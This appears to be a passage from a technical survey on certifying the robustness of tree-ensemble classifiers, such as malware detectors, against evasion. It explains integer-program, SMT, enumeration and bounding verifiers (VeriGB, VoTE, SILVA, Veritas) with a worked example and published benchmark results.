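Only the split variables need to be declared as integers. Once they are all 0 or 1, the constraints force the leaf variables to be 0 or 1 as well. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore declare the leaf variables continuous, which gives the solver fewer variables to branch on.

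The integer program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble's. For EMBER's first baseline, it has at most 3,000 split variables and 3,100 leaf variables. The time to solve it can still grow exponentially with the number of split variables.

### Putting a price on each move

The cheapest way into an interval is to its nearest edge, so each interval has a single, fixed cost. Feature *b* starts at 0.40. Staying at or below 0.45 costs nothing, reaching the middle interval takes a change of 0.05, and passing 0.60 takes a change of 0.20. The expression 0.20 − 0.05q₁ − 0.15q₂ gives exactly these three values, so the cost is linear in the split variables. The same construction works for other measures:

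| Measure | Cost of changing *a* | Cost of changing *b* | Lowest total for an evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 + p₁ − p₂ | 1 − q₁ | 2 |
| L1 | 0.05 + 0.05p₁ − 0.05p₂ | 0.20 − 0.05q₁ − 0.15q₂ | 0.25 |
| L2, squared | 0.0025 + 0.0025p₁ − 0.0025p₂ | 0.04 − 0.0025q₁ − 0.0375q₂ | 0.0425 |
| Rules from the previous section | 1 + p₁ − p₂ | 15 − 5q₁ − 10q₂ | 16 |

For L2, the program minimises the squared distance because, unlike the distance itself, it is a sum of per-feature costs. For L-infinity, the program adds a variable β, constrains each feature's L1 cost to be at most β, and minimises β, which then equals the largest change to any single feature.

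Kantchelian and colleagues also allow a different L0 weight for each feature. Since the program weights each interval separately, moving a feature up can add more to the total than moving it down. The table's last row uses the two rules from the previous section. Moving *b* into its middle interval takes one step, which adds 5, and passing 0.60 takes three steps. The minimum total is 16, so the file is safe at every budget below 16, which fills a gap in the earlier budget table.

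If the attacker can't make a certain move, a constraint excludes it. For example, if the attacker can only raise *a*, the constraint p₁ = 0 is enough.

Constraints can also describe features that depend on each other. For a yes-or-no feature split at 0.5, a split variable of 1 means "no". Exactly one feature in a one-hot group of K is "yes", so the group's split variables must add up to K − 1. A two-word phrase can be present only if both of its words are, so p_word ≤ p_phrase for each word. For EMBER's hashed imports, one constraint can limit the total change across all slots to the number of functions an attacker adds. Each added constraint may allow more certificates, but it must hold for every file an attacker could produce.

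### The answer for the example file

The example is small enough to solve by hand. Replacing the leaf variables with split variables turns the evasion constraint into

−0.6 + 1.8(p₂ − p₁) + 0.2q₁ + 0.7q₂ ≤ 0.

The difference p₂ − p₁ is 1 if *a* lies in its middle band and 0 otherwise. If it is 1, the left side is at least 1.2, so every evasion has to move *a* out of the band. If q₂ is 1, the left side is at least 0.1, so *b* has to pass 0.60 as well. With both changes, the score is −0.6.

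The smallest change that evades detection therefore changes *a* by 0.05 and *b* by just over 0.20. The minimal distances are 2 in L0, 0.25 in L1, about 0.206 in L2 and 0.20 in L-infinity. The attacker reaches the L0 distance exactly by changing two features, but can only approach the other three because *b* = 0.60 still follows the left branch. An L-infinity certificate with a radius of 0.20 is valid, but any larger radius includes an evasion.

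Solvers can't handle "just over" directly, so Kantchelian and colleagues add a guard value of 0.0001, which is of the same order as their solver's numerical tolerance. The program would therefore report an L-infinity distance of 0.2001.

### What a solver proves if it stops early

A MILP solver uses branch and bound rather than trying every combination of split variables. It starts with a relaxed problem, in which these variables can take any value from 0 to 1. This problem is much easier to solve, and its minimum can't be higher than the true one because it allows everything the original problem allows. If any split variables are fractional in the solution, the solver picks one and creates two subproblems, with that variable set to 0 in one and to 1 in the other.

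For the L1 distance of the example file, the relaxed problem has a minimum of about 0.117, at q₁ = q₂ = ⅔. A real file can't have these fractional values, but the minimum already proves that there is no evasion within an L1 distance of 0.117. The solver then branches on q₂. Setting q₂ to 1 makes evasion impossible, and setting it to 0 raises the minimum to about 0.233, with p₂ − p₁ = ⅓. Branching on p₁ and p₂ raises the minimum to 0.25, where all the variables are whole numbers and the search ends.

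A solver that runs out of time therefore still has a lower bound on the minimal distance, and an upper bound if it has found an evasion. To check a single budget, the solver can stop once the lower bound exceeds the budget or it finds an evasion within the budget. In the example, checking an L1 budget of 0.2 takes only one branching step.

Researchers don't always report both bounds. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened one model by training it on evasions, and the solver hadn't finished after a day on a six-core machine. They then gave the solver an evasion from a faster attack as a starting point and reported the best one it found within an hour. This gives only an upper bound on the smallest change needed to evade the model, so the model may be easier to evade than they reported.

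### Trees against other models in 2016

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models and found tree ensembles to be the most brittle. The models had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in images of 784 pixels. The researchers chose this task partly because pixels can change independently of each other, which is not true of most malware features. They trained the models on 11,876 images and measured evasion distances on 100 test images that all seven classified correctly.

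| Model | Test error | Evasion distance |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with an L1 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 4) | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest (80 trees of depth up to 22) | 0.20% | Exact |
| Two sets of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Upper bound |
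| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | Upper bound |

The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to evade in all four norms, despite their low error rates. Tiny changes in L1 or L2 were enough. The support vector machine appeared to be the hardest.

The comparison with the linear models is reliable, since all of those distances are exact. It is less certain that the trees were weaker than the neural network and the support vector machine, because a better attack might have found closer evasions of those two. The neural network was also small, with layers of 60, 60 and 30 units, and none of the seven models was trained for robustness. The results show that an accurate tree ensemble can be very easy to evade, but they don't show how tree-based malware detectors compare with neural ones today.

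### What makes the program slow

The number of split variables determines the size of the search. Mišić (2017), in *Optimization of Tree Ensembles*, developed a nearly identical program for finding the input with the highest predicted value, for uses such as drug design and pricing. He says the constraints that tie leaves to splits are a main reason the program is large, since every node in every tree adds two. He proposes two remedies. The first leaves out the constraints for nodes below a certain depth. This reduced problem allows more combinations than the real trees do, so its optimum is a valid bound on the true optimum, and the bound tightens as the cutoff depth increases. The second starts without most of these constraints and adds only those that a proposed solution violates.

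Mišić also explains why it helps to define the variables as "at or below this threshold" rather than "between these two thresholds". Suppose a feature has nine thresholds and the solver branches on the fifth. Setting the variable to 1 also sets all the higher ones to 1, and setting it to 0 also sets all the lower ones to 0, so each branch keeps half of the ten intervals. With one variable per interval, setting a variable to 1 would fix the interval, but setting it to 0 would rule out only that interval.

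The relaxed problem can also be too loose. *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations* (Biggs and Perakis, 2023) gives an example with a single tree that first checks whether a feature is at most 5 and then whether it is at most 2. One corner of the relaxed problem sets both split variables and the variables for the middle and right leaves to ½. No mixture of real inputs produces this combination, because half the mixture would need a value of 2 or less, which neither leaf allows. Requiring the middle leaf's variable to be at most the first split variable minus the second would rule it out.

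Biggs and Perakis propose several tighter versions of the program. One has no fractional corners for a single tree, and it sometimes saved a lot of time on ensembles with few trees. Another generally didn't speed up the full search but gave much better bounds from the relaxed problem, particularly with few features. Better bounds are useful for certification even if the solver never finishes.

*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) describes the original program as still the most frequently used method for checking robustness. In the paper's experiments, its running time varied widely with the model. On a web spam dataset with 254 features, processing 10,000 inputs took about 24 minutes for boosted trees, or 0.14 seconds per input. On a physics dataset with only 33 features, it took 3.7 hours. Random forests were much slower, and on six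 of the ten datasets the solver reached a six-hour limit before trying all the inputs. On larger models, a single input can take minutes.

Cascioli and colleagues found a way to reuse work between inputs. On the two datasets they examined in detail, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evasions. Their method therefore fixes all but the most commonly changed features at their current values, removes the branches that the input can no longer reach, and searches the smaller ensemble for up to a second. If it finds no evasion, it runs the full search. This made the web spam run on boosted trees 4.3 times faster without losing any evasions that the full search could find. The speedup comes from inputs that have an evasion. A robust input still needs the full search, because an evasion could exist that changes the features the method fixed.

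### Logic solvers

Often it is enough to know whether an evasion exists within a given radius. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes this check as potentially much easier than finding the minimal distance. Chen and colleagues point out that repeating the check in a binary search over the radius also narrows down the minimal distance.

Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, answer the fixed-radius question with an SMT solver. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. Such a solver takes a formula that combines "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic, and looks for values that make it true. Their tool, VeriGB, describes each tree as a choice between its leaves. Tree 1 of the example detector becomes

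(a ≤ 0.45 and t₁ = −1.0) or (a > 0.45 and t₁ = 0.8).

The full formula combines the descriptions of all three trees with the condition t₁ + t₂ + t₃ ≤ 0 and the limits on *a* and *b*. With an L-infinity radius of 0.20, no values satisfy the formula, which proves that the file is robust within that radius. With a radius of 0.21, the solver could return *a* = 0.45 and *b* = 0.61 as an evasion.

Before searching, VeriGB removes every leaf outside the radius, which makes small radii much easier to check than large ones. For the example file, only one leaf per tree remains at a radius of 0.04, so no search is needed. At 0.20, VeriGB removes only the leaf for *b* above 0.60.

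Einziger and colleagues tested VeriGB on models that recognise all ten handwritten digits, using 200 images with a ten-minute limit per image. The results below are for changes of at most 1 on a 0–255 grey scale.

| Tree depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Evasion found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
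| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The most accurate model has the fewest proofs of robustness, but it may not be the least robust, because 60% of the images were undecided and the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. Deeper trees were less robust where there were few timeouts. Among models with about 95.7% accuracy, VeriGB proved 53% of images robust for 100 trees of depth 4, but only 27.5% for 18 trees of depth 20, with no timeouts for the deeper model.

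High confidence did not reliably indicate robustness either. One model classified an image as a 1 with 95% confidence, but after changes of at most 3 grey levels per pixel, it classified the image as a 7 with 90% confidence. A malware score far above the decision threshold may likewise be easy to lower.

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), a study of models that predict earthquake damage to the ground, explains that an SMT solver in theory always reaches an answer on formulas of this kind. It may still take too long in practice. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* deals with timeouts by dividing the allowed set in two, at the split that makes the most leaves unreachable, and running the solver on each half. The process can repeat, and several machines can share the work. If it stops early, the parts where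 the solver has ruled out an evasion are proved safe, and the undecided parts show where verification is difficult. An analyst may recognise that some of the undecided parts contain no realistic files and exclude them.

SMT formulas can also express more general questions, such as whether two files that differ in only one feature can get very different scores. A MILP is the more natural choice for finding the cheapest evasion because it minimises the cost directly.

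### Listing the combinations that exist

Enumeration works without a general-purpose solver. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, present VoTE, a tool that goes through the trees one at a time. It starts with the allowed set as a box, cuts the box along the leaves of the first tree, cuts each piece along the leaves of the second tree, and so on. It drops any empty piece, along with every combination that would have followed from it. Each piece that remains after the last tree has a single score, which VoTE checks.

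This works well if the trees often split on the same features, because many combinations are then contradictory. With six features, VoTE could verify forests of 25 trees of depth up to 20. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, the trees had few features in common, so few combinations could be ruled out. After 72 hours, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani gave up on listing every combination for five trees of depth 10. To test robustness on these images, they limited changes to one window of 5 × 5 pixels at a time. An attacker who can change thousands of malware features at once would cause the same problem.

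A later version of VoTE avoids much of the listing by calculating a range of possible scores for each piece of the input space. In the example, an L-infinity radius of 0.20 allows *a* from 0.30 to 0.70 and *b* from 0.20 to 0.60. The lowest reachable leaves in each tree add up to −1.0 − 1.0 + 0.3 = −1.7, which doesn't rule out an evasion. VoTE then cuts this box along tree 1. If *a* is at most 0.45, tree 2 can only contribute +0.8, so the score is at least −1.0 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.1. If *a* is above 0.45, the score is at least 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.1. Both pieces are safe, so the proof needs two pieces instead of six rectangles.

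In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) tested this version on whole digit images, again with changes of at most one grey level. For 150 boosted trees of depth 10, it ran for just under two hours on one processor core and left 68 images undecided after 60 seconds each. With 32 cores, it took less than five minutes but left 79 undecided. On one core it used 231 megabytes of memory, while Silva, a tool with a similar approach, used about 34,600 megabytes. VoTE works through one combination at a time, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of trees.

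Exact tools also have to match the detector's arithmetic. VoTE uses the same 32-bit numbers as the libraries that trained its models and sums the trees' outputs in the same order, because a different order can change the rounding. In the example file, 0.4 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.6 in standard 64-bit arithmetic, so a verifier that ignores this rounding error would wrongly report that *b* can pass the split threshold at a radius of 0.20.

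## Computing certified bounds when exact search is too slow

A bounding verifier certifies a file without finding its minimal evasion distance. For a given budget, it computes a lower bound on the file's score over the allowed set and certifies the file if that bound is above the decision threshold. Bounding verifiers differ mainly in how many trees they consider together. Considering more trees together brings the bound closer to the true lowest score but takes longer.

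### One tree

For a single tree, measuring the distance from the input to each leaf box is fast enough, so no bound is needed. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen and colleagues do this in time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features.

They also give a faster version for L-infinity, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes alone. It starts at the root and tracks one number, the largest change to any feature that the path has required so far. When a branch goes to the other side of the split from the file, the number becomes the gap between the file's value and the split threshold, if that gap is larger. At a leaf, the number is the distance from the file to that leaf's box.

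In tree 3 of the example detector, the example file, which has b = 0.40, needs a change of 0.05 to take the right branch at the root and a change of 0.20 to take the right branch at the next node. That second branch ends at the tree's only negative leaf, so if tree 3 were the whole detector, the minimal evasion distance would be 0.20.

The method does not extend to several trees, because a single change to the file has to work on all of them. The nearest negative leaf in tree 1 requires an entropy of at most 0.45, and the nearest one in tree 2 requires an entropy above 0.55. Each leaf is only 0.05 away, but no file can reach both.

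### Leaves as the nodes of a graph

Chen and colleagues represent these conflicts as a graph. Each node is a leaf that the attacker can reach within the allowed set. An edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap, which means some input reaches both. A clique is a set of nodes in which an edge joins every pair, so a clique with one leaf from each tree is a combination in which no two leaves conflict.

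If every two boxes in a set overlap, then all the boxes share a common point. This isn't true of all shapes, since three coins on a table can overlap in pairs around an empty gap. For any feature, each box allows an interval of values. Let L be the highest lower end of these intervals. Every interval overlaps the one that starts at L, so every upper end is above L, and values just above L lie in all the intervals. Because a box restricts each feature separately, choosing one such value for each feature gives a point that lies in all the boxes.

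The intersection is a box. An L-infinity ball is also a box, so the argument can include it. The valid tuples are therefore exactly the cliques with one leaf per tree. Verification becomes a search for the clique with the lowest sum of leaf values, which is the attacker's best result.

For the example file and an L-infinity radius of 0.20, the leaf for b > 0.60 is unreachable, so the graph has six nodes. Every pair of leaves from different trees is joined by an edge, except a ≤ 0.45 and a > 0.55. The graph has six cliques of three leaves, one for each rectangle that the allowed set touches. The lowest clique sum is 0.1, so the file is safe at this radius.

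The graph also shows why exact verification takes polynomial time when the number of features is fixed. With d features and K trees of at most n leaves each, the boundaries of the boxes divide the space into at most roughly (2Kn)ᵈ cells, which limits the number of cliques.

### Merging a few trees at a time

The simplest bound ignores the edges and adds up the lowest reachable leaf of each tree. The sum can't be higher than the true lowest score, because every real input reaches one leaf in each tree. At a radius of 0.05, the example file can reach the negative leaf of tree 1 but not that of tree 2, since a = 0.55 still follows the left branch. The sum is −1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.3, which is positive, so the bound certifies this radius. At any larger radius, both negative leaves are reachable and the sum is negative. This bound therefore certifies only 0.05, a quarter of the true distance.

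Chen and colleagues' multi-level algorithm takes the edges into account a few trees at a time:

1. Drop every leaf whose box lies outside the allowed set.
2. Divide the trees into small groups, usually of two to four.
3. In each group, find every clique with one leaf per tree. Replace it with a "pseudo-leaf" whose box is the intersection of the leaves' boxes and whose value is their sum.
4. Add up the lowest pseudo-leaf of each group to get a bound.
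5. Treat each group as a single tree and go back to step 2.

Each round rules out more impossible combinations, so the bound rises or stays the same. When a single group remains, its pseudo-leaves are the cliques of the full graph and the bound is exact. Merging 100 trees in pairs takes seven rounds to reach a single group. The number of pseudo-leaves can grow exponentially, so the user sets a maximum number of rounds in advance. If merging stops early, the bound is still valid but may be looser.

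One round recovers the exact distance of 0.20 for the example detector if trees 1 and 2 are in the same group. The group has three pseudo-leaves, with values −0.2, 1.6 and −0.2. At a radius of 0.20, the lowest leaf of tree 3 within reach is +0.3, so the bound is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1. Just beyond 0.20, tree 3 can contribute −0.4, and the bound falls to −0.6. Grouping trees 1 and 3 would not help, because they use different features and their leaves never conflict. The certified radius would still be 0.05 after the first round.

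Chen and colleagues also describe a dynamic programming variant that puts the trees (or groups) in a sequence and checks for conflicts only between neighbours. A path takes one leaf from each tree so far, and each leaf must overlap the one before it. For each leaf, the variant stores the lowest total of any path that ends there. In the order 1, 2, 3, it finds the conflict and certifies a radius of 0.20 without any merging. In the order 1, 3, 2, trees 1 and 2 are no longer neighbours, so a path can go from a ≤ 0.45 through tree 3 to a > 0.55, and the certified radius drops back to 0.05.

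Solving only the linear programming relaxation of the integer program also gives a bound. For the example file, the solution has q₁ = q₂ = ⅔ and p₁ = p₂. The required change in *b* is then 0.20 − 0.05 × ⅔ − 0.15 × ⅔, or about 0.067, and the change in *a* is 0.05. The certified radius is the larger of the two, about 0.067.

| Method | Certified L-infinity radius for the example file |
|---|---|
| Lowest leaf of each tree | 0.05 |
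| Linear program | 0.067 |
| Merging trees 1 and 2 first | 0.20 |
| Exact search | 0.20 |

### How fast and how tight the bounds are

Chen and colleagues compared their multi-level algorithm with the integer program and the linear program on boosted trees from XGBoost. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and used a ten-step binary search to find the largest radius they could certify for each input. The distances and times below are averages per input, and the times for the multi-level algorithm include all ten steps.

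| Dataset | Trees | Features | Exact distance | Time | Linear program's bound | Multi-level bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 10 | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.064 | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 20 | 8 | 0.049 | 0.061 s | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.018 s |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 22 | 0.030 | 4.64 s | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.10 s |
| Covtype | 80 | 54 | 0.028 | 355 s | 0.005 | 0.022 | 3.39 s |
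| MNIST | 200 | 784 | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.003 | 0.011 | 5.14 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 784 | 0.014 | 1,150 s | 0.003 | 0.012 | 11.8 s |
| HIGGS | 300 | 28 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.00035 | 0.0022 | 1.29 s |

The largest speedup was on HIGGS, a particle physics dataset. The integer program took 68 minutes per input, while the multi-level algorithm took 1.29 seconds and gave a bound that was 79% of the exact distance. This percentage is approximate because the exact distance was averaged over only 50 inputs and the bound over 500. Across all the standard models, the bound ranged from 66% (on web spam) to 100% of the exact distance.

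On HIGGS, the linear program took 50 minutes and certified only an eighth of the exact distance. Dynamic programming tightened the HIGGS bound from 79% to 82% of that distance, but increased the time to 22.1 seconds.

The algorithm works for any box-shaped allowed set because only the first step depends on the set's shape, so each feature can have its own limits on increases and decreases. Chen and colleagues also use boxes to find features that are harmless by themselves. They let one feature take any value and fix all the others. If the verifier certifies the input, no change to that feature alone can flip the verdict.

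### Other norms and one-split trees

An L-infinity limit applies to each feature separately, while an L1 or L2 limit is a single budget shared by all the features, so changing one feature leaves the attacker less room to change the others. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how much harder this shared budget makes verification, even for the simplest ensembles.

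A stump is a tree with a single split. All the stumps that use the same feature add up to one step function of that feature, so the ensemble's score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. For L-infinity, a verifier can find the lowest value of each function within the radius and add them up. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this to compute the exact answer in polynomial time. L0, where the attacker can change up to k features, is also easy, because the verifier can work out the largest drop in score that each feature can cause and add up the k largest.

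The example detector belongs to this easy class because each of its trees uses only one feature. The largest drop in score is 1.8 from changing *a* and 0.9 from changing *b*. The score starts at 2.1, so changing one feature can lower it to no less than 0.3, but changing both can lower it to −0.6.

Wang and colleagues prove that exact verification of stumps is NP-complete for L1, L2 and every other norm between L0 and L-infinity. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In the L1 case, each item becomes a feature with one stump. The item's weight is the distance to the split threshold, its value is the drop in score from crossing that threshold, and the weight limit is the attacker's budget. A weighted directional cost gives the attacker the same kind of choice.

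Wang and colleagues also derive a fast bound from the knapsack problem. They divide the attacker's budget into small steps and go through the features one by one, storing the lowest score the attacker can reach for each amount of budget spent. They round in the attacker's favour, so the result may be too pessimistic but is never unsafe. On ensembles of 20 stumps, this method was 40 to 120 times faster than the integer program. The share of test inputs without a certificate was at most 0.1 percentage points higher than with exact verification.

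Their exact L0 results show the risk of relying on one norm. The stumps had been trained for robustness to L-infinity perturbations, but when an attacker could change a single feature, the breast cancer model failed on about 95% of test inputs, counting those it already got wrong, and the diabetes model failed on all of them. These models have only ten and eight features, respectively, so one feature is a large part of the input. On images of the digits 2 and 6, which have 784 pixels, the share was still 26%.

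For full trees, Wang and colleagues adapt the multi-level algorithm. An L1 ball is a diamond rather than a box, so leaf boxes that overlap each other and the ball may share no point inside the ball. Suppose the L1 budget for the example file is 0.22. The leaf for a ≤ 0.45 is 0.05 away and the leaf for b > 0.60 is just over 0.20 away. Each is within the budget and their boxes overlap, but reaching both takes a total change of more than 0.25. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the distance from the file to the intersection of each clique's boxes and discard the clique if this distance exceeds the budget.

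In the example, merging trees 1 and 2 certifies an L1 distance of only 0.20, because the whole budget can still go to changing *b* in tree 3. Merging all three trees gives the exact 0.25. The same check would work for any cost that is a sum over features. On ensembles of 20 trees, the L1 version gave the exact share of uncertified inputs on four datasets and overestimated it by 0.2 percentage points on the fifth. It was only two to eight times faster than the integer program, which is already quick on such small models.

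### Splitting only the undecided regions

The multi-level algorithm treats all parts of the allowed set the same way. A verifier can instead start with a crude bound and refine it only in the parts where the verdict is still uncertain. VoTE's later version does this, and so does SILVA, the tool that Ranzato and Zanella (2020) present in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*.

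Abstract interpretation checks a program by running it on a simple description of many inputs at once and calculating a range that contains every possible output. SILVA describes the inputs as a box. For each class, it adds up the lowest scores that each tree's reachable leaves could contribute, and separately adds up the highest. If the correct class's lowest total is above every other class's highest total, the whole box is safe. If the verdict is wrong throughout the box, SILVA returns the box as a set of evasions. Otherwise, it cuts the box along the leaves of the next tree and checks each piece, beginning with the one most likely to contain an evasion.

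Ranzato and Zanella prove that this procedure gives the right answer if it runs to the end. The proof requires a shape that can represent both sides of every split exactly, and boxes can do this for ordinary trees. If a split compares the sum or difference of two features with a number, the verifier can use octagons instead.

SILVA was tested on all 10,000 MNIST test images, with changes of at most one grey level out of 255. For 100 boosted trees of depth 10, it took 147 seconds, compared with 974 seconds for the version of VoTE available at the time. For 150 trees, VoTE had not finished after seven hours, while SILVA took about 2.6 hours with a limit of 60 seconds per image. The share of robust images was 92.2%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points because some images remained undecided.

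A few difficult inputs can account for much of the running time. On Sensorless, a dataset of electric motor measurements with 48 features, Ranzato and Zanella verified 25 boosted trees of depth 7 against changes of 1%. Verification took 0.82 seconds per input on average, and 99.79% of inputs took less than 30 seconds, but one took about 23 minutes. Memory can also run out. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), which proposes ensembles restricted so that verification is easy, reports that SILVA left 168 MNIST images undecided for a conventional ensemble, even with 100 gigabytes of memory.

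*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) explains that SILVA can be slow because it in effect stacks the trees, attaching a copy of the next tree to each leaf of the previous one. The number of leaves therefore grows very quickly, and SILVA relies on settling most branches before expanding them.

### Following the most dangerous combination first

The verifier Veritas, which Devos, Meert and Davis introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, also builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time, but uses an estimate to decide which combination to extend. The estimate is the sum of the values of the leaves chosen so far, plus the lowest leaf value in each remaining tree among the leaves that overlap all the chosen ones. The leaves used for the remaining trees may conflict with each other, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

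Veritas uses A* search, which keeps a list of partial combinations and always extends the one with the lowest estimate. At any moment, the lowest estimate on the list is a valid lower bound on the score. When a complete combination reaches the top of the list, its score is the true minimum. The search never extends a combination whose estimate is above that minimum.

For the example file and a radius of 0.21, the search begins with an estimate of −1.0 − 1.0 − 0.4 = −2.4. Choosing the leaf a ≤ 0.45 in tree 1 rules out the negative leaf of tree 2, which raises the estimate to −0.6. The other leaf of tree 1 also gives −0.6. Veritas extends one of the two, finds that b > 0.60 is reachable, and completes the combination with a score of −0.6. Any point in all the boxes and the allowed set, such as a = 0.45 and b = 0.61, is an evasion. The multi-level algorithm can produce such a point only if it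 merges all the trees.

On large ensembles, a complete combination may take a long time to reach the top. Veritas can then give less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, so that it completes some combinations quickly. These may not be the worst ones for the detector, but each corresponds to a real input, so its score shows that the detector's score can go at least that low. The user thus gets an upper and a lower bound on the detector's lowest score, and both improve as the search runs.

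Devos, Meert and Davis compared Veritas with the integer program and the multi-level algorithm. They used the same numbers of trees and tree depths as Chen and colleagues, but tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each new tree adds to the sum. Bounds are percentages of the exact L-infinity distance, and times are averages per input.

| Dataset | Exact: time | Multi-level: bound | Multi-level: time | Veritas: bound | Veritas: time |
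|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 37.3 s | 56.9% | 2.88 s | 99.2% | 0.51 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 s | 86.8% | 0.25 s | 90.8% | 6.47 s |
| HIGGS | 2,640 s | 46.3% | 2.87 s | 88.1% | 1.45 s |
| ijcnn1 | 9.31 s | 90% | 2.82 s | 99.5% | 0.33 s |
| MNIST | 30.2 s | 83.5% | 4.26 s | 85.5% | 2.21 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.66 s | 91.7% | 0.07 s | 95.1% | 1.60 s |

Veritas had the tighter bound on every dataset, though it was not always faster. The multi-level bound on HIGGS was much looser here than the 79% that Chen and colleagues reported, so tightness can vary a lot between models of the same size. The integer program was faster than in the earlier experiments, particularly on the 1,000 trees that distinguish 2s from 6s. It took 0.66 seconds per image, less than Veritas, and Devos, Meert and Davis could not explain why. Exact search is therefore worth trying before settling for a bound.

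Stopping exact search early is less useful, because the solver's bounds in these experiments stayed very loose until just before the end. The integer programs ran for 114 hours in total, and stopping each one once its lower bound reached 80% of its upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes.

The multi-level algorithm is hard to stop at a convenient point for a different reason. On ten Covtype inputs, it averaged 0.43 seconds with two rounds of merging and 11 seconds with three, and no setting gave a running time in between. With four rounds, it ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory, whereas Veritas never used more than 150 megabytes.

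Most of these benchmarks use small L-infinity radii, which put most leaves out of reach before the search starts. A realistic box for malware may let some features take almost any value, so there are far more combinations to check. An earlier version of the Veritas paper tested this harder case with random limits on the features, and nearly all leaves were reachable in the hardest problems. Veritas narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the highest score to at most half of the upper bound in over 95% of problems on three of the four datasets, and in 69% on HIGGS. The multi-level algorithm achieved this in only 3% to 11% of problems. Many of the gaps may still be too wide to decide whether a sample is robust.

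Veritas can also limit how many features change. In one test, a model predicted a YouTube video's view count from the words in its title and description, and Veritas searched for a few extra words that would raise the prediction most. For a video with the words "epic" and "challenge", adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude. An attacker who adds a limited number of imports to a program must solve a similar search problem.

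### More than two classes

A detector that separates malware from benign files outputs one score, but a model that also identifies the malware family outputs one per class. Verifiers usually compare two classes at a time. This works if the attacker only wants a wrong answer, because any other class only has to outscore the correct one. It can fail if the attacker wants a particular class, because that class has to outscore all the others on the same input.

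*Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) gives a three-class example in which one input makes class 0 score higher than class 1, another makes it score higher than class 2, and no input does both. The paper extends Veritas to compare the target class with the highest-scoring other class at every step of the search. On six real datasets, the pairwise method, which compares the target with one other class at a time, left 7% to 30% of targeted attacks on boosted trees unresolved. The extended method resolved all of them, but the models were kept small, with 5 to 20 trees per class, so that no search would time out.

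### Work from 2025 and 2026

Model size is still the main obstacle to exact verification. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) measured verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds with an integer program, depending mostly on the dataset, and found that time grows exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees, whether or not they were trained for robustness. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the depth and number of trees and how much from how each method chooses splits.

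*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) uses a symbolic method to measure sensitivity, which concerns how changes to chosen features affect the output. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) studies another kind of unreliable behaviour. Neither property certifies a particular file.

*Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) produces certified radii for a linear model built from the paths that inputs take through a forest, but not for the forest. The radii measure distance between those paths rather than changes in the original features, so a malware analyst could not use them to determine how many imports an attacker could add without changing the prediction.

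### Bracketing the true distance with attacks

A small lower bound can mean that a small change to the file would evade detection or that the verifier is imprecise. An upper bound from an attack can help distinguish these cases, since the true minimum distance to evasion lies between the two bounds.

The upper bound from an attack can be looser than the certified lower bound. On HIGGS, the attack Chen and colleagues ran found evasions at an average distance of 0.015, while the multi-level lower bound was 0.0022. The exact average was 0.0028, so almost all of the gap came from the attack. On the small breast cancer model, the bounds were closer, with a lower bound of 0.208 and an upper bound of 0.221. This attack uses only the model's decisions, so it has no direct information about where the splits are.

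An attacker or analyst who has the model can do better by moving an evasion to the point in its rectangle nearest the original file. The score is constant within each rectangle, so the new point still evades detection. Suppose an attack on the example file finds a = 0.30 and b = 0.70, at an L-infinity distance of 0.30. Its rectangle is a ≤ 0.45 and b > 0.60. Moving to the nearest corner cuts the distance to just over 0.20, which matches the certified radius. Devos and colleagues also describe a 2020 attack that repeatedly moves between neighbouring combinations of leaves.

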